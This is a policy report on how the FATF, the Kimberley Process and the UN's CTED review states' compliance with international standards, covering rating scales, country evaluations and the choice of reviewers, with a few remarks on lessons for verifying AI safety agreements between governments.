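# Peer Review of How States Carry Out International Standards, and Its Use for AI Safety Obligations

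## What peer review of states is, and the three systems compared

In peer review of states, governments check how one of them carries out a standard that applies to them all. Experts read the country's laws, question its officials, usually during a visit, and write a report. Other governments then discuss the findings and press the country to fix any weaknesses.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich economies, runs dozens of these examinations a year, and much of the vocabulary comes from there. Pagani's *Peer Review*, a paper on the OECD's practice, defines the method as a systematic assessment of one state's performance by other states, meant to help the reviewed state make better policy and comply with agreed standards. Iannantuoni, Dietrich and Reinsberg find such reviews in fields as far apart as finance, the environment and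 human rights. They write that the forms vary, but states always evaluate a state. For comparing real systems, it is more useful to define peer review slightly more widely, as an examination of a state's compliance in which other member states supply the reviewers, discuss the findings, or do both.

Peer review resembles three other ways of checking compliance. In self-reporting, a government describes its own conduct and nobody has to check the description. In inspection by an international agency, the agency employs the inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, verifies nuclear material with its own staff, who answer to the agency. In a private audit, a firm checks a client against a standard, usually for a fee from the client, and other governments have no part in the verdict.

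Actual systems mix these methods. Nearly every peer review starts from the government's own account of what it has done. A reviewer who knows the job then reads that account and can ask for proof. The reviewer usually works for a government that will also be reviewed, which gives the reviewer a reason to be fair but also a reason to be lenient.

### Why governments accept it, and how it is supposed to work

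Peer review places few legal burdens on a government. Such reviews usually cannot punish a state that ignores their recommendations, as *Peer review and compliance with international anticorruption norms* (2021) notes. In the *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), ministers of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the world's standards against money laundering, said they did not intend to create legal rights or obligations. Their governments also committed themselves in the mandate to carry out the standards in full and to undergo evaluations that FATF publishes. The founding document of the Kimberley Process, which certifies rough diamonds, includes an acknowledgement that "state sovereignty should be fully respected", in the copy titled *Kimberly Process certification* (2017).

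Governments that submit to review also gain a voice in the review of their neighbours and competitors. Benson, in *Digging Down into the Kimberley Process*, reports that many participants encourage review visits because the teams recommend improvements. Benson writes for the World Diamond Council, the industry's own body, which has an interest in the scheme's reputation. But the motive is plausible, because an official who has asked the finance ministry for more customs staff may welcome foreign reviewers who recommend the same thing.

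Since nobody can compel the reviewed state, peer review has to influence it in some other way. Four mechanisms recur in the literature and in these bodies' accounts of themselves.

Peer pressure works on officials because they must explain failings to counterparts whom they will meet again and whose cooperation they need on other matters. Officials also learn by seeing how another country solved the same problem, and assessors take ideas home. Conzelmann (2023), in *Peer reviews*, separates benchmarking and collective learning from the "more robust techniques" of peer and public pressure. Pressure can hinder learning, since a government that expects criticism has less reason to speak openly about its problems.

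Comley (2019), in *Peer review in the context of regional integration*, doubts that pressure achieves much unless a country comes to see the policy as in its own interest, and argues that durable reviews therefore concentrate on mutual learning and support. If Comley is right, a review can help a government that is partly willing to act but will do little to sway one that has decided not to.

A review can affect a state's reputation beyond the officials who take part. This effect depends on publication, which gives parliaments, journalists and rival states a report to quote, and the three systems treat publication very differently.

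Market reaction is the most indirect mechanism and, for FATF, the most famous. FATF's *Financial Action Task Force 30 Years* (2019) describes how it works. FATF publicly names a country with serious weaknesses, and banks and regulators abroad then treat dealings with it as riskier. The country's firms face higher costs or lose business, and its government reforms to recover its position. Some of these steps depend on private decisions. *International cooperation* (2026), from the Finnish financial supervisor FIN-FSA, explains that FATF does not require tougher customer checks for countries on its grey list, the milder of its two public lists. A bank that retreats from such a country does so on its own judgement. Scholars disagree about how strongly markets react, and FATF is not a neutral source on its own influence.

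### The three systems

**The Financial Action Task Force (FATF).** Leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989 to stem the flow of drug money through banks. Within a year, its 16 original members had agreed on 40 Recommendations covering the laws, rules and operations a country needs to detect and punish money laundering. In 1991 FATF began to monitor whether its members were carrying them out. It extended its work to terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and to the financing of weapons proliferation in 2012. Indonesia became the 40th member, according to FATF's *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2024). Two of the 40 members are organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. Russia remains suspended, as FATF (2026) confirmed after its June meeting.

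FATF calls its peer review mutual evaluation. Trained experts from other countries, known as assessors, examine technical compliance (whether the required laws and institutions exist and are in force) and effectiveness (whether the system produces the results the standard is meant to achieve). The process takes up to 18 months, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, and the country bears the burden of proof. The Plenary, the meeting of all members, discusses the draft report at one of its three sessions a year. A secretariat at the OECD's headquarters in Paris supports the work and helps keep reports consistent. In June 2026 the Plenary adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye under a new round of evaluations, in which each country receives a list of priority fixes and has three years to make them.

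**The Kimberley Process.** Conflict diamonds are rough stones sold to fund rebel wars. Governments, the diamond industry and civil society groups set up the Kimberley Process in 2000 to keep these diamonds out of legitimate trade, according to the World Diamond Council's *Kimberley Process*. The resulting certification scheme began in 2003. Its central requirement is that every shipment of rough diamonds crossing a border must carry a certificate, and the exporting country must have controls that make the certificate credible. The Kimberley Process now has 60 participants representing 86 states, because the European Union's 27 members count as one participant.

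Benson writes that the scheme's architects devised its peer review system because they saw that its credibility would depend on every participating country meeting the minimum requirements. A plenary at Sun City, South Africa, agreed the system in 2003, less than a year after the scheme's launch, and later plenaries revised it in 2006 and 2019. Participants report every year, and teams drawn from governments, industry and civil society make review visits at least every five years. The chair of the Process can also send a special review mission where there are credible signs of non-compliance. According to the Kimberley Process, its Working Group on Monitoring organises the visits and assesses the annual reports. Botswana chairs this committee, with the European Union as vice-chair. The chair of the Process changes every year, and its published governance chart lists India for 2026 and Ghana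 as next in line. The Process has little permanent staff. Its secretariat in Gaborone, Botswana, provides administrative support, according to *Kimberley Process Intersessional Meeting*, by India's Department of Commerce.

**The Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate.** After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which requires every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' funds and deny them safe haven. The resolution also set up the Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all 15 Council members, to monitor compliance. In 2004 the Council gave the committee an expert staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), and in December 2025 it renewed CTED's mandate for three years.

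The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *What We Do* describes CTED's two main tools. One is the detailed implementation survey, a structured desk record that draws on the state's own information, international organisations and public sources. The other is the country visit, which needs the host government's approval. By September 2024 CTED had made more than 205 visits to over 119 states. Visits now also cover the Council's later resolutions on incitement, foreign terrorist fighters and terrorist financing.

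This system is hardly peer review by a strict definition, since UN staff do the examining. It belongs in the comparison because the committee they work for is made up of states. A designer can learn a good deal from a system in which professionals collect the evidence and governments decide what to do about it. The peers are unequal, however, because 15 governments oversee the compliance of all the others, and five of the 15 are permanent members of the Security Council.

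### How rules written by a few came to apply to nearly all

Sixteen members drafted the first FATF standards. More than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to them, and most took no part in writing them.

From 1993 onwards, governments formed nine FATF-style regional bodies, from the Caribbean to Central Africa, which extended the standards beyond FATF's own members. Members of these bodies endorse the Recommendations and evaluate one another. At first each body used its own method, but by 2004 all had agreed to use FATF's assessment methodology, as had the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank for the assessments they conduct. A country in southern Africa therefore faces the same criteria as Germany. The regional bodies attend FATF's Plenary as associate members and contribute to new standards, but only FATF's own members belong to the Plenary, which takes the decisions.

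A country can in principle stay out of FATF's peer reviews, but FATF has made this difficult in practice. Under criteria published in 2019, a jurisdiction that does not take part in a regional body, or does not allow timely publication of its evaluation, can for that reason alone be referred to the International Co-operation Review Group, the FATF group that proposes countries for public listing. The Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task Force* says that non-members take part through regional groups and that countries with inadequate rules come under political pressure.

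The United Nations gave the FATF standards an authority that a group of 16 members could not give them alone. Security Council resolutions call on states to implement the FATF Recommendations in full to fight terrorist financing, and resolution 2462 of 2019 recognised FATF's essential role in setting the standards. Such endorsements do not turn all 40 Recommendations into law, but they can make particular ones binding. Marshall Billingslea, FATF's president at the time, wrote that resolution 2462 had turned the FATF principle that states must criminalise all types of terrorist financing into binding international law.

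The Kimberley Process also has UN backing, but it spread more directly, mainly through its trade rules. *India Hosts Kimberley Process Intersessional Meeting 2026 in Mumbai* (2026), from the Indian exporters' council GJEPC, traces the scheme to General Assembly resolution 55/56 of 2000, and the Security Council also endorsed it. The Kimberley Process' *Find answers to the big challenges we face* explains that participants may import rough diamonds only from other participants and export only to them. Once the main buying countries had joined, a producer outside the scheme had almost nobody to sell to lawfully.

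The scheme's wording barely reflects that force. In the text that the European Union annexed to its law, *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), participants only "recommend" the scheme's provisions, and each participant "should ensure" that certificates accompany exports. The obligation comes from national or EU law, which customs officers can enforce. According to Benson, the main justification for the Process's much-criticised practice of deciding by consensus is that it lacks legal authority, so states have to agree beforehand because they cannot be ordered to comply.

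Resolution 1373 bound every UN member state from the day it was adopted, whether or not the state had a vote, so it did not have to spread in this way. It had this force because the Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. Yet its review is in some ways the gentlest of the three. The host can decline a visit, the desk survey goes only to the state concerned, and much of the follow-up consists of matching the state with donors who can help. FATF can do a country more harm, even though its mandate creates no obligations. This comparison counts against the assumption that a treaty must come first and that consequences will follow from it.

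| | FATF | Kimberley Process | CTED |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Non-binding ministerial mandate | Non-binding scheme; national laws | Binding Council resolution |
| **Reviewers** | Trained national experts | Governments, industry, civil society | UN expert staff |
| **Evidence** | Laws, results, on-site visit | Annual reports, trade statistics, visits | Desk survey, visits by consent |
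| **Ratings** | Compliance and effectiveness | No published grades | No published grades |
| **Adoption** | Plenary; consensus to overrule assessors | Team report to monitoring group | CTED reports to Committee |
| **Publication** | Full report online | Normally members only | Survey to the state only |
| **Consequences** | Follow-up, possible public listing | Repeat visits, possible loss of trade | Dialogue, technical assistance |

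People who design AI agreements look to these systems because a government that would refuse foreign inspectors in its leading laboratories may still answer other governments' questions under rules it helped write. FATF also interests them because it began with 16 members and no treaty, and an agreement among the few states that produce advanced AI might have to begin similarly.

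## Turning a standard into ratings

Recommendation 3 of the FATF standards requires countries to make money laundering a crime. An assessor needs more than that rule to rate a country, because its law might cover drug money but not bribes, or might have no gaps but never have been used to prosecute anyone. FATF's methodology, the manual that assessors follow, therefore breaks each of the 40 Recommendations into detailed criteria for judging the law and has a separate part for judging results. A full evaluation produces 51 ratings, one for each Recommendation and one for each of the 11 immediate outcomes that a working system should achieve.

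The present version of the methodology dates from 2022 and FATF last amended it in June 2026, according to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* (2022). The criteria have to change when the standards do. That same month, for example, FATF updated Recommendation 6 so that sanctions against terrorists do not block money and goods meant for humanitarian aid.

Both rating scales have four levels. The definitions below follow the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026), a training company's guide for banks and other firms.

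| Technical compliance | Shortcomings in the law | Effectiveness | Outcome achieved | Improvements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compliant** | None | **High** | To a very large extent | Minor |
| **Largely compliant** | Minor | **Substantial** | To a large extent | Moderate |
| **Partially compliant** | Moderate | **Moderate** | To some extent | Major |
| **Non-compliant** | Major | **Low** | Negligibly or not at all | Fundamental |

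The labels can mislead. A "moderate" rating for effectiveness sounds like a pass, but it means that the country needs major improvements.

### Grading the law: Recommendation 3

The methodology divides Recommendation 3 into 11 criteria. One requires a country's money laundering offence to follow the definitions in two UN treaties, the 1988 Vienna Convention on drug trafficking and the 2000 Palermo Convention on organised crime. Another requires the country to treat all serious crimes as predicate offences, meaning crimes that generate the money being laundered. These must cover at least a range of offences in every category on a FATF list that includes fraud, corruption, smuggling and environmental crime.

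Under the criteria, prosecutors must be able to show that money came from crime even if no court has convicted anyone of the original crime, and courts must be able to infer from the circumstances what the accused knew. The law must also cover the proceeds of crimes committed abroad, make companies liable as well as people, and set penalties that deter.

This part of the evaluation is largely a review of documents. For each criterion, the government cites the statute, regulation or court ruling it relies on. The assessors read these texts and mark the criterion as met, mostly met, partly met or not met. After marking every criterion, they choose one grade for the Recommendation as a whole.

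Assessors weigh the criteria rather than averaging the marks, because some criteria matter more than others and the importance of a gap depends on the country's risks. Suppose two countries have the same money laundering offence, and its only flaw is that it leaves out the proceeds of smuggling. If one country has little contraband, assessors might call the gap minor and rate the law largely compliant. If the other is Malaysia, a transit hub for smuggled drugs, wildlife, weapons and migrants, assessors would have reason to call the gap moderate or worse, which would lower the rating. (Malaysia's actual law does not have this gap.) Assessors can also mark a Recommendation as not applicable if it concerns something that does not exist in the country.

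No numerical threshold separates a minor shortcoming from a moderate one, so the line between largely and partially compliant is a matter of judgement. Countries argue about it when other members discuss the draft.

### Grading results: Immediate Outcome 7

In the round of evaluations before 2013, assessors gave each Recommendation a single grade that covered both law and practice. A country could be marked down because its statute was defective or because nobody enforced it, and the grade alone did not show which. A government could also get much of the way to a good report by passing a model law. In February 2013 the Plenary adopted a methodology that rates effectiveness separately, according to the chronology in FATF's *Türkiye*. FATF says it wants to ensure that countries are using the laws they pass.

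Immediate Outcome 7 is the practical counterpart of Recommendation 3. A country achieves it when the authorities investigate money laundering, prosecute the offenders and punish them in ways that deter others. Assessors work through a set of questions, known in the methodology as core issues. They ask how well police and prosecutors identify and investigate possible cases, including by tracing the money while colleagues investigate the original crime. They compare the cases brought with the country's main risks, and check whether prosecutors pursue different kinds of laundering, such as laundering by professionals for others or laundering of money from foreign crimes. They also look at the sentences, and at what the authorities do when there is a good reason why they did not secure a laundering conviction.

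The methodology lists examples of useful evidence for each outcome. For this one, they include the number of investigations, prosecutions and convictions, the share of cases that reach court, typical sentences, and accounts of complex cases that succeeded or collapsed. Assessors can also ask whether investigators have enough staff and how quickly they can obtain financial records. A country may offer other evidence. Assessors do much of the testing during the visit, in about two weeks of interviews with officials and private firms.

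The methodology has no rule that turns a number of convictions into a grade. A country might convict 200 people of money laundering every year, nearly all of them small drug dealers who banked their own takings, while its main threat comes from corrupt officials who buy property through shell companies. An assessor who compared those convictions with the risks would find that the authorities had barely touched the main problem, and could rate the outcome moderate or low despite the high count.

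### What changed in 2022

Assessors already had to consider risk under the 2013 version, but FATF gave it more weight in the 2022 text. It wants assessors to concentrate on the highest-risk areas, and not only on low-risk ones where convictions are easier to obtain. Recommendations to the country are now more specific and carry deadlines. The cycle has shortened to six years, from an average of about ten in earlier rounds.

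FATF also regrouped some of the outcomes. In the 2013 version, one outcome covered the supervision of all regulated businesses and another covered the precautions those businesses took. FATF now assesses supervision and precautions together, but separates banks, other financial firms and crypto companies from the non-financial businesses that launderers also use, such as lawyers, estate agents and casinos. As a result, a country that supervises its estate agents poorly can no longer offset this in the same rating by supervising its banks well.

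FATF started its fifth round of evaluations in 2024, and each regional body will switch when it finishes its previous round. Until then, two versions are in use, and FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* lists their results in separate tables. It also cautions that assessors in the new round judge laws against updated standards. A country's technical grade may therefore be lower than last time only because the standard has risen.

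### Malaysia: sound law, few convictions

FATF published its first two fifth-round reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in December 2025. *Malaysia's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) gives the country's laws high ratings, finding them compliant with 24 of the 40 Recommendations and largely compliant with the other 16. Its ratings for results are lower, with six outcomes substantial, five moderate and none high. The table compares these ratings with those in FATF's *Canada*, which come from a report published in September 2026.

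| Immediate outcome | Malaysia, 2025 | Canada, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **1.** Understanding risk and coordinating policy | Substantial | Substantial |
| **2.** International cooperation | Moderate | Substantial |
| **3.** Supervision and precautions: financial and crypto firms | Substantial | Moderate |
| **4.** Supervision and precautions: non-financial businesses | Moderate | Moderate |
| **5.** Preventing misuse of companies and trusts | Moderate | Moderate |
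| **6.** Use of financial intelligence | Substantial | Substantial |
| **7.** Investigating and prosecuting money laundering | Moderate | Moderate |
| **8.** Recovering criminal assets | Moderate | Moderate |
| **9.** Investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing | Substantial | Substantial |
| **10.** Preventing terrorist financing | Substantial | Substantial |
| **11.** Preventing proliferation financing | Substantial | Substantial |

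The gap between law and results is clearest in Outcome 7. Malaysia fully complies with the Recommendations on the laundering offence and on the responsibilities and powers of investigators. Yet the assessors found that the country "faces significant challenges" in turning investigations into prosecutions and convictions.

Part of the explanation is the investigation into 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB), a state investment fund from which billions disappeared. FATF credits Malaysia with showing that it could handle a complicated, high-profile case, but the investigation left law enforcement agencies less able to pursue other money laundering cases. In most of their investigations and prosecutions, Malaysian authorities also rarely asked foreign counterparts for formal legal help, which is a serious weakness in a country exposed to cross-border crime.

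Asset recovery shows why assessors need to check what a total consists of. Malaysia recovered €8.11 billion between 2019 and February 2025, according to The Star's *Malaysia's 1MDB money laundering probe a significant achievement, says report* (2025), and 75 per cent of it was linked to 1MDB. Most of the 1MDB assets came back through civil forfeiture actions and settlements abroad. FATF describes the other €2 billion or so as largely tax recovered on the proceeds of crime. The total is large, but it is weak evidence of how often Malaysia takes the profits from ordinary fraudsters or smugglers. The assessors rated this outcome moderate.

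Malaysia had not prosecuted anyone for terrorist financing at the time of its 2015 evaluation. After 2019 it convicted seven people, with prison sentences from 18 months to six years, and received a substantial rating for Outcome 9 even though the assessors doubted that the punishments would deter. The seven convictions earned a better rating than the €8 billion did because the assessors judge each result against the risk it is meant to reduce. Anyone who copies the scale for another field would also need to know that field's risks, because the figures alone would not determine the ratings.

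FATF's key recommended actions for Malaysia, meaning its priority fixes, include a sustained increase in money laundering prosecutions and convictions. The Star's *Watchdog upgrades Malaysia's illicit finance rating* (2025) presented the evaluation as an improvement on the "Enhanced Measures" of 2015, but also quoted the finding about convictions.

### Canada and Türkiye

Canada's laws are weaker than Malaysia's by FATF's measure. Assessors rated Canada compliant or largely compliant with 36 Recommendations and only partially compliant with four. Even so, Canada's results matched Malaysia's, with six outcomes rated substantial and five moderate.

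In four of the five outcomes where Canada's results were rated moderate, its laws also fell short. The partially compliant Recommendations cover supervision of financial institutions (Outcome 3), supervision of non-financial businesses (Outcome 4), transparency about who owns companies (Outcome 5) and confiscation (Outcome 8). New legislation might improve all four outcomes. In the fifth, Outcome 7, Canada's laundering offence is fully compliant, like Malaysia's, but FATF called for stronger investigation and prosecution of sophisticated laundering, as Reuters reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Canada should strengthen prosecution of sophisticated financial crime, global watchdog says* (2026). Another statute would probably do little to improve that enforcement.

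Türkiye has an even wider gap. Its new evaluation rated it compliant or largely compliant on 38 of 40 Recommendations, but rated its effectiveness substantial on only three outcomes and moderate on the other eight, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review*. The finance ministry said the findings confirmed that the country had no strategic deficiencies. Türkiye received no low effectiveness ratings, which count heavily when FATF decides whom to monitor more closely, but by FATF's own definitions it still needs major improvements in eight of 11 areas.

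In 2019 FATF assessors gave Türkiye two substantial ratings for effectiveness, seven moderate and two low. By 2023, after amending its laws, Türkiye was rated compliant or largely compliant on 39 of the 40 Recommendations. In the 2026 evaluation, none of the effectiveness ratings was low, but most were still moderate. Türkiye had fixed most of its laws within seven years, but that was far too little time to make the system work well. The comparison is rough because FATF has changed both the standards and some of the outcomes since 2019, and the drop from 39 to 38 may mean nothing.

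### Should a country lose marks for weak courts?

A finance ministry can draft a good money-laundering law, but Outcome 7 depends on independent judges and on prosecutors free from political interference, neither of which the ministry can secure. Mariano Federici, a former head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit, makes this argument in a 2026 article for *The RUSI Journal*. His current employer, the consultancy K2 Integrity, summarises it.

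Federici examined FATF's fourth-round reports on Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. He argues that evaluations often treat the rule of law, corruption, judicial independence and administrative capacity as background, although these conditions cause many of the poor results. Inconsistent courts and powerful organised crime limit how well even a well-designed system against money laundering can work. Assessors who give these limits too little weight may blame the people running the system for failures caused by conditions outside it.

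The methodology requires assessors to consider what it calls structural elements, which include political stability, accountable institutions, the rule of law and a capable, independent judiciary. They must also consider corruption and how many people lack access to banks. If a missing structural element helps to explain a poor result, they should identify it in the report. But the rating depends on how far the country achieves the outcome, so explaining that corrupt courts contributed to a poor result does not raise the rating.

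FATF has good reason not to raise grades to allow for bad courts, since doing so would make the countries with the worst courts look safer than they are. A foreign bank deciding whether to trust payments from a country needs to know how likely the authorities are to catch a launderer, whatever the cause of their failures. Federici wants assessors to separate the shortcomings that anti-money-laundering reforms can fix from those with deeper causes, but he does not ask for higher grades. According to K2 Integrity, he opposes any dilution of the standards or return to checking laws alone.

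That distinction matters most when FATF sets deadlines. Malaysia has three years to show a sustained rise in convictions. If its prosecutors are overstretched, more staff and better training could produce one. In a country where courts routinely acquit the well connected, the same instruction might lead prosecutors to secure a run of easy convictions of minor offenders, a practice FATF tried to discourage in 2022. An assessor who had identified the courts as the cause could recommend a more useful remedy, though probably one that no financial regulator has the power to carry out.

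It is uncertain how common the problem is, because Federici's evidence comes from three countries in one region, all evaluated under the 2013 version. Canada's result also suggests that the courts are not to blame for every weak rating. It too received only a moderate rating for Outcome 7, though few people would describe its judiciary as captured or its politics as unstable. Complex laundering cases are hard to prosecute anywhere. But Federici is right that a single grade cannot show whether a weak result comes from a difficult task, a badly run agency or a broken court, so the assessors have to explain this in the text.

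### The Kimberley Process: requirements without grades

The Kimberley Process has never had a rating scale like this. Participants must meet minimum requirements, many of which are concrete enough for a reviewer to check by looking. Company guidance from the Responsible Jewellery Council, which sets standards for jewellery businesses, describes the main ones. Every import and export of rough diamonds must pass through a government office. For exports, the office verifies the source of the stones, packs them in tamper-resistant containers and issues a certificate. Each certificate must resist forgery, carry its own number, describe the contents of the shipment and name the country of origin.

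A reviewer can establish most of this in a day at the export office by matching the numbers on the blank certificates kept there against the register. The answers are close to yes or no, and a participant with few trained officials can understand exactly what it has to do. A buyer in Antwerp who relies on the certificate also relies on every check made before the exporting government issued it.

Those checks are much harder to verify, because a control can exist without working. Where thousands of people dig for diamonds by hand along rivers, an export office may issue properly completed certificates for stones whose origin nobody knows. FATF would rate the law as good and the outcome as poor. Kimberley reviewers have no separate rating for results, so they must describe the weakness in words and recommend improvements.

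Benson notes that every review visit follows the standard terms of reference in the Process's latest decision on peer review. But the teams do not give grades, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether one producer's controls are better than another's, or whether they have improved since the last visit. A team also has no formal way to record partial compliance. It can find only that a country meets the minimum requirements or that it fails to meet them, which puts the country's diamond trade in question. Most real systems of control fall somewhere between the two.

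Because the Process gives no grades, governments have no rating to dispute, and nobody can turn its visits into a league table. Officials may also be more willing to discuss a weakness with reviewers if doing so cannot lower a grade. But the verdict then depends heavily on how the team describes what it saw, and therefore on who was on the team.

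## Choosing the reviewers: officials, UN staff, industry and civil society

FATF borrows its assessors from governments, usually five or six for each country reviewed. The Kimberley Process also borrows officials, but sends them with people from the diamond industry and campaign groups. CTED uses its own experts and invites specialists from other international organisations. Who pays the reviewers and where they return to work afterwards affect how much they know and how blunt they can be.

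### FATF: officials on loan

Every FATF assessment team must include at least one legal, one financial and one law enforcement expert (FATF, 2024). Together, the members must understand the precautions expected of banks, casinos, lawyers and estate agents. If a country faces an unusual risk, FATF can add an assessor who knows the subject. These rules come from the October 2024 text of its procedures, which FATF amended again in June 2026.

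FATF members volunteer most of the assessors, and FATF's president confirms the team through the Secretariat, normally at least seven months before the visit. Selection takes account of language, the country's type of legal system, and the balance of regions and sexes on the team. It also depends on how candidates performed in training and whether they can "communicate with diplomatic sensitivity".

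The training for assessors is short. The IMF's *Joint Assessor Training* describes a course held in Shenzhen in March 2025 for members of the Eurasian Group, one of the FATF-style regional bodies. After a compulsory test and online course, candidates spent five days practising reviewing laws, interviewing officials, writing a report and presenting it to a plenary. The organisers wanted people who had already done relevant work, such as prosecuting launderers, supervising banks or confiscating criminal assets. FATF tries to include at least one assessor who has done an evaluation before, so the rest of the team may be new to it.

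Anyone chosen from the Shenzhen course had to be available for three months of full-time work over 14 months, including three to five weeks of travel. At that rate, a team of six does a year and a half of skilled, full-time work to examine one country. FATF normally discusses two or three reports at each of its three annual plenaries, so it needs roughly 30 to 54 assessors a year for its own evaluations. The regional bodies need many more. Speakers at a 2017 meeting said almost 250 assessors were needed to meet the evaluation target, according to a summary by the Global NPO Coalition on FATF, a network of non-profit organisations.

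Regional bodies continue to train assessors. The Eurasian Group trained 34 experts in Astana in February 2026 (EAG 2026), and the Asia/Pacific Group trained more than 40 in Manila that October (APG, *Latest News*). But FATF can use trained assessors only if their employers agree to release them, and the best candidates are often the investigators and supervisors whom their agencies can least spare.

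### The Secretariat and the outside reviewers

Since the assessors have other jobs and many of them are new, the Secretariat provides continuity. Its staff explain how the Plenary has interpreted a criterion, handle contact with the country and check that the evidence supports the analysis. They also draft the annex on technical compliance from the assessors' analysis. GIABA (2026), the regional body for West Africa, considers three staff members best for most evaluations, or about one for every two assessors.

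This gives the staff considerable influence over a report that formally belongs to the assessors. That is probably a good thing, because a staff member who has worked on ten reports can tell whether one team treated a gap more harshly than another team did. An assessor who has examined only one country has no basis for that comparison.

Three outside reviewers, two from FATF and one from another assessment body, also check the drafts. None may come from the same country as an assessor. They first comment on which risks the team plans to concentrate on. Later they have three weeks to check the second full draft for ratings that the analysis does not support and for conflicts with earlier FATF decisions. They cannot change the report, but the assessors must answer every substantive comment, and the country sees the comments. In MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's regional body, the FATF Secretariat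 acts as one of the reviewers under the *Rules of procedure for the 6th round of mutual evaluations*.

### Making every member supply experts

Every government benefits from careful reports on other countries, but would rather keep its best prosecutors at home than lend them as reviewers. FATF therefore expects each member to contribute a minimum amount, calculated by a formula that the Plenary sets. Members can contribute assessors, outside reviewers, experts who judge progress after the report, and lead reviewers for the group that monitors the weakest countries. Every two years, the Secretariat updates its estimate of how many people are needed. It gives members non-binding targets and reports on their progress to the Plenary at least once a year.

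The current round ends in June 2031. A member that has not met its minimum by then must pay a charge that reflects the value of the people it failed to provide. The Plenary decides how to measure that value.

The procedures do not give the formula, but an early FATF draft from 2022 proposed a sliding scale on which the largest countries would provide assessors at least nine times during the round. The draft also mentioned a minimum of five, which it called "a huge effort for smaller countries". To help those countries, it offered them priority in joining teams and some choice over which countries they assessed. The 2024 text omits both the numbers and the offer. Dropping the choice of country was sensible, because governments could use it to assess friends or rivals.

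The charge has two weaknesses as an incentive. It is due only at the end of the round, so a member could send nobody for years without paying anything. And if the charge only matches the cost of an assessor, some governments may prefer to pay it and keep their investigator, so FATF would have the money but still lack the expert. The Plenary can also suspend or expel a member for a serious or continuous failure to meet its basic commitments, but it seems very unlikely to expel a government for falling two assessors short.

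MONEYVAL gives members less freedom to pay instead of providing experts. Each member must provide experts for at least three evaluations during the present round. It may pay instead only in exceptional cases, and the payment must cover the cost of recruiting, training and using a replacement. If an assessor's contribution arrives late or falls below the minimum quality, the head of the delegation from the assessor's country has two weeks to get an acceptable one. If a substantial contribution still does not arrive, MONEYVAL's chair raises the matter with the country's ambassador to the Council of Europe.

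A new review body would need something similar, because governments can meet a quota by sending people who have passed the course but are not good reviewers. The problem would be worse in AI safety, where fewer officials have the necessary skills.

### The Kimberley Process: three-sided teams

Every year, governments and observers in the Kimberley Process nominate experts for review visits. According to Benson, nominees must know the scheme's rules, have technical expertise and have worked on some part of the scheme in a country that produces or trades diamonds. The team leader should have taken part in earlier visits and, ideally, speak the host country's language.

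A team generally has five members, or more if it needs to split up for field trips. It should have a reasonable geographical balance, and the rules encourage including someone from the region. No government or observer organisation may send more than two people. The visit usually takes no more than a working week, compared with 13 to 16 working days for a typical FATF visit.

Mixing officials, industry and civil society is useful because each notices different things. A customs officer can tell whether an export office keeps proper records. An experienced diamond buyer may notice that a parcel of stones does not look like the output of the mine named in the paperwork. A campaigner who knows the mining areas may have heard from diggers that dealers carry stones across the border at night. A team of officials alone might find the export office in order and miss the other two problems.

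According to Benson, team members act as professionals, not as representatives of their governments or organisations, and the report should reflect the whole team's opinion. Civil society therefore helps to write the findings, which it never does in a FATF evaluation. But one campaigner on a team of five has limited influence. The other members may include an official from a country that buys the host's diamonds and a representative of the companies that trade them, who both have reasons to want exports to continue.

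### CTED: permanent staff and visiting specialists

CTED leads its own visits on behalf of the Counter-Terrorism Committee and can bring in specialists from other organisations. The International Civil Aviation Organization can send a specialist in airport security, INTERPOL one in police databases, and the World Customs Organization one in border controls. Others may come from regional organisations or from the UN's offices on drugs and crime and on counter-terrorism.

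This arrangement avoids some of FATF's difficulties. CTED does not have to persuade a finance ministry to lend an official for three months, and its staff can compare what they see in one country with what they saw in others. The UN pays them, the UN Charter forbids them to take instructions from any government, and they do not return after a review to work for a minister who may have been lobbied.

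They still answer to a committee of governments, however, and the visiting specialists may have their own interests. The Security Council has called on UN bodies to use CTED's assessments when they design assistance projects, and some of the organisations that join the visits also run such projects. An expert whose employer offers training courses for border guards has some reason to conclude that the guards need training, and although that conclusion may well be right, someone else should check it.

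FATF's procedures also allow CTED experts to join its assessment teams case by case, provided that CTED offers the same in return.

### How independent are the reviewers?

FATF members contribute people instead of money, so an assessor normally stays on the payroll of the government that lent them. Before seeing confidential material, assessors must sign a confidentiality agreement and disclose any conflict between their role and their professional or private interests. Disclosure works well enough for a prosecutor who owns shares in a bank in the country under review, but less well for one whose government is negotiating a trade agreement with that country, since that prosecutor may have no personal interest to declare.

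The assessed country also controls some of the conditions in which the team works. It provides the team's office and, where necessary, the interpreters. FATF requires it to protect the team's private discussions, including by preventing the use of listening devices. MONEYVAL also requires the interpreters to be independent.

FATF gives assessed countries no say in choosing their assessors, except that an expert from a regional body, the IMF or the World Bank can join only with the country's consent. MONEYVAL lets a member make a "principled and reasoned objection" to an assessor, after which the Secretariat may propose someone else. MONEYVAL's rule seems better for a new body. A country should be able to point out that an assessor comes from a government with which it is in open conflict, but a veto would let governments remove anyone with a reputation for toughness. Requiring reasons and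 leaving the decision to the Secretariat makes the right to object harder to abuse.

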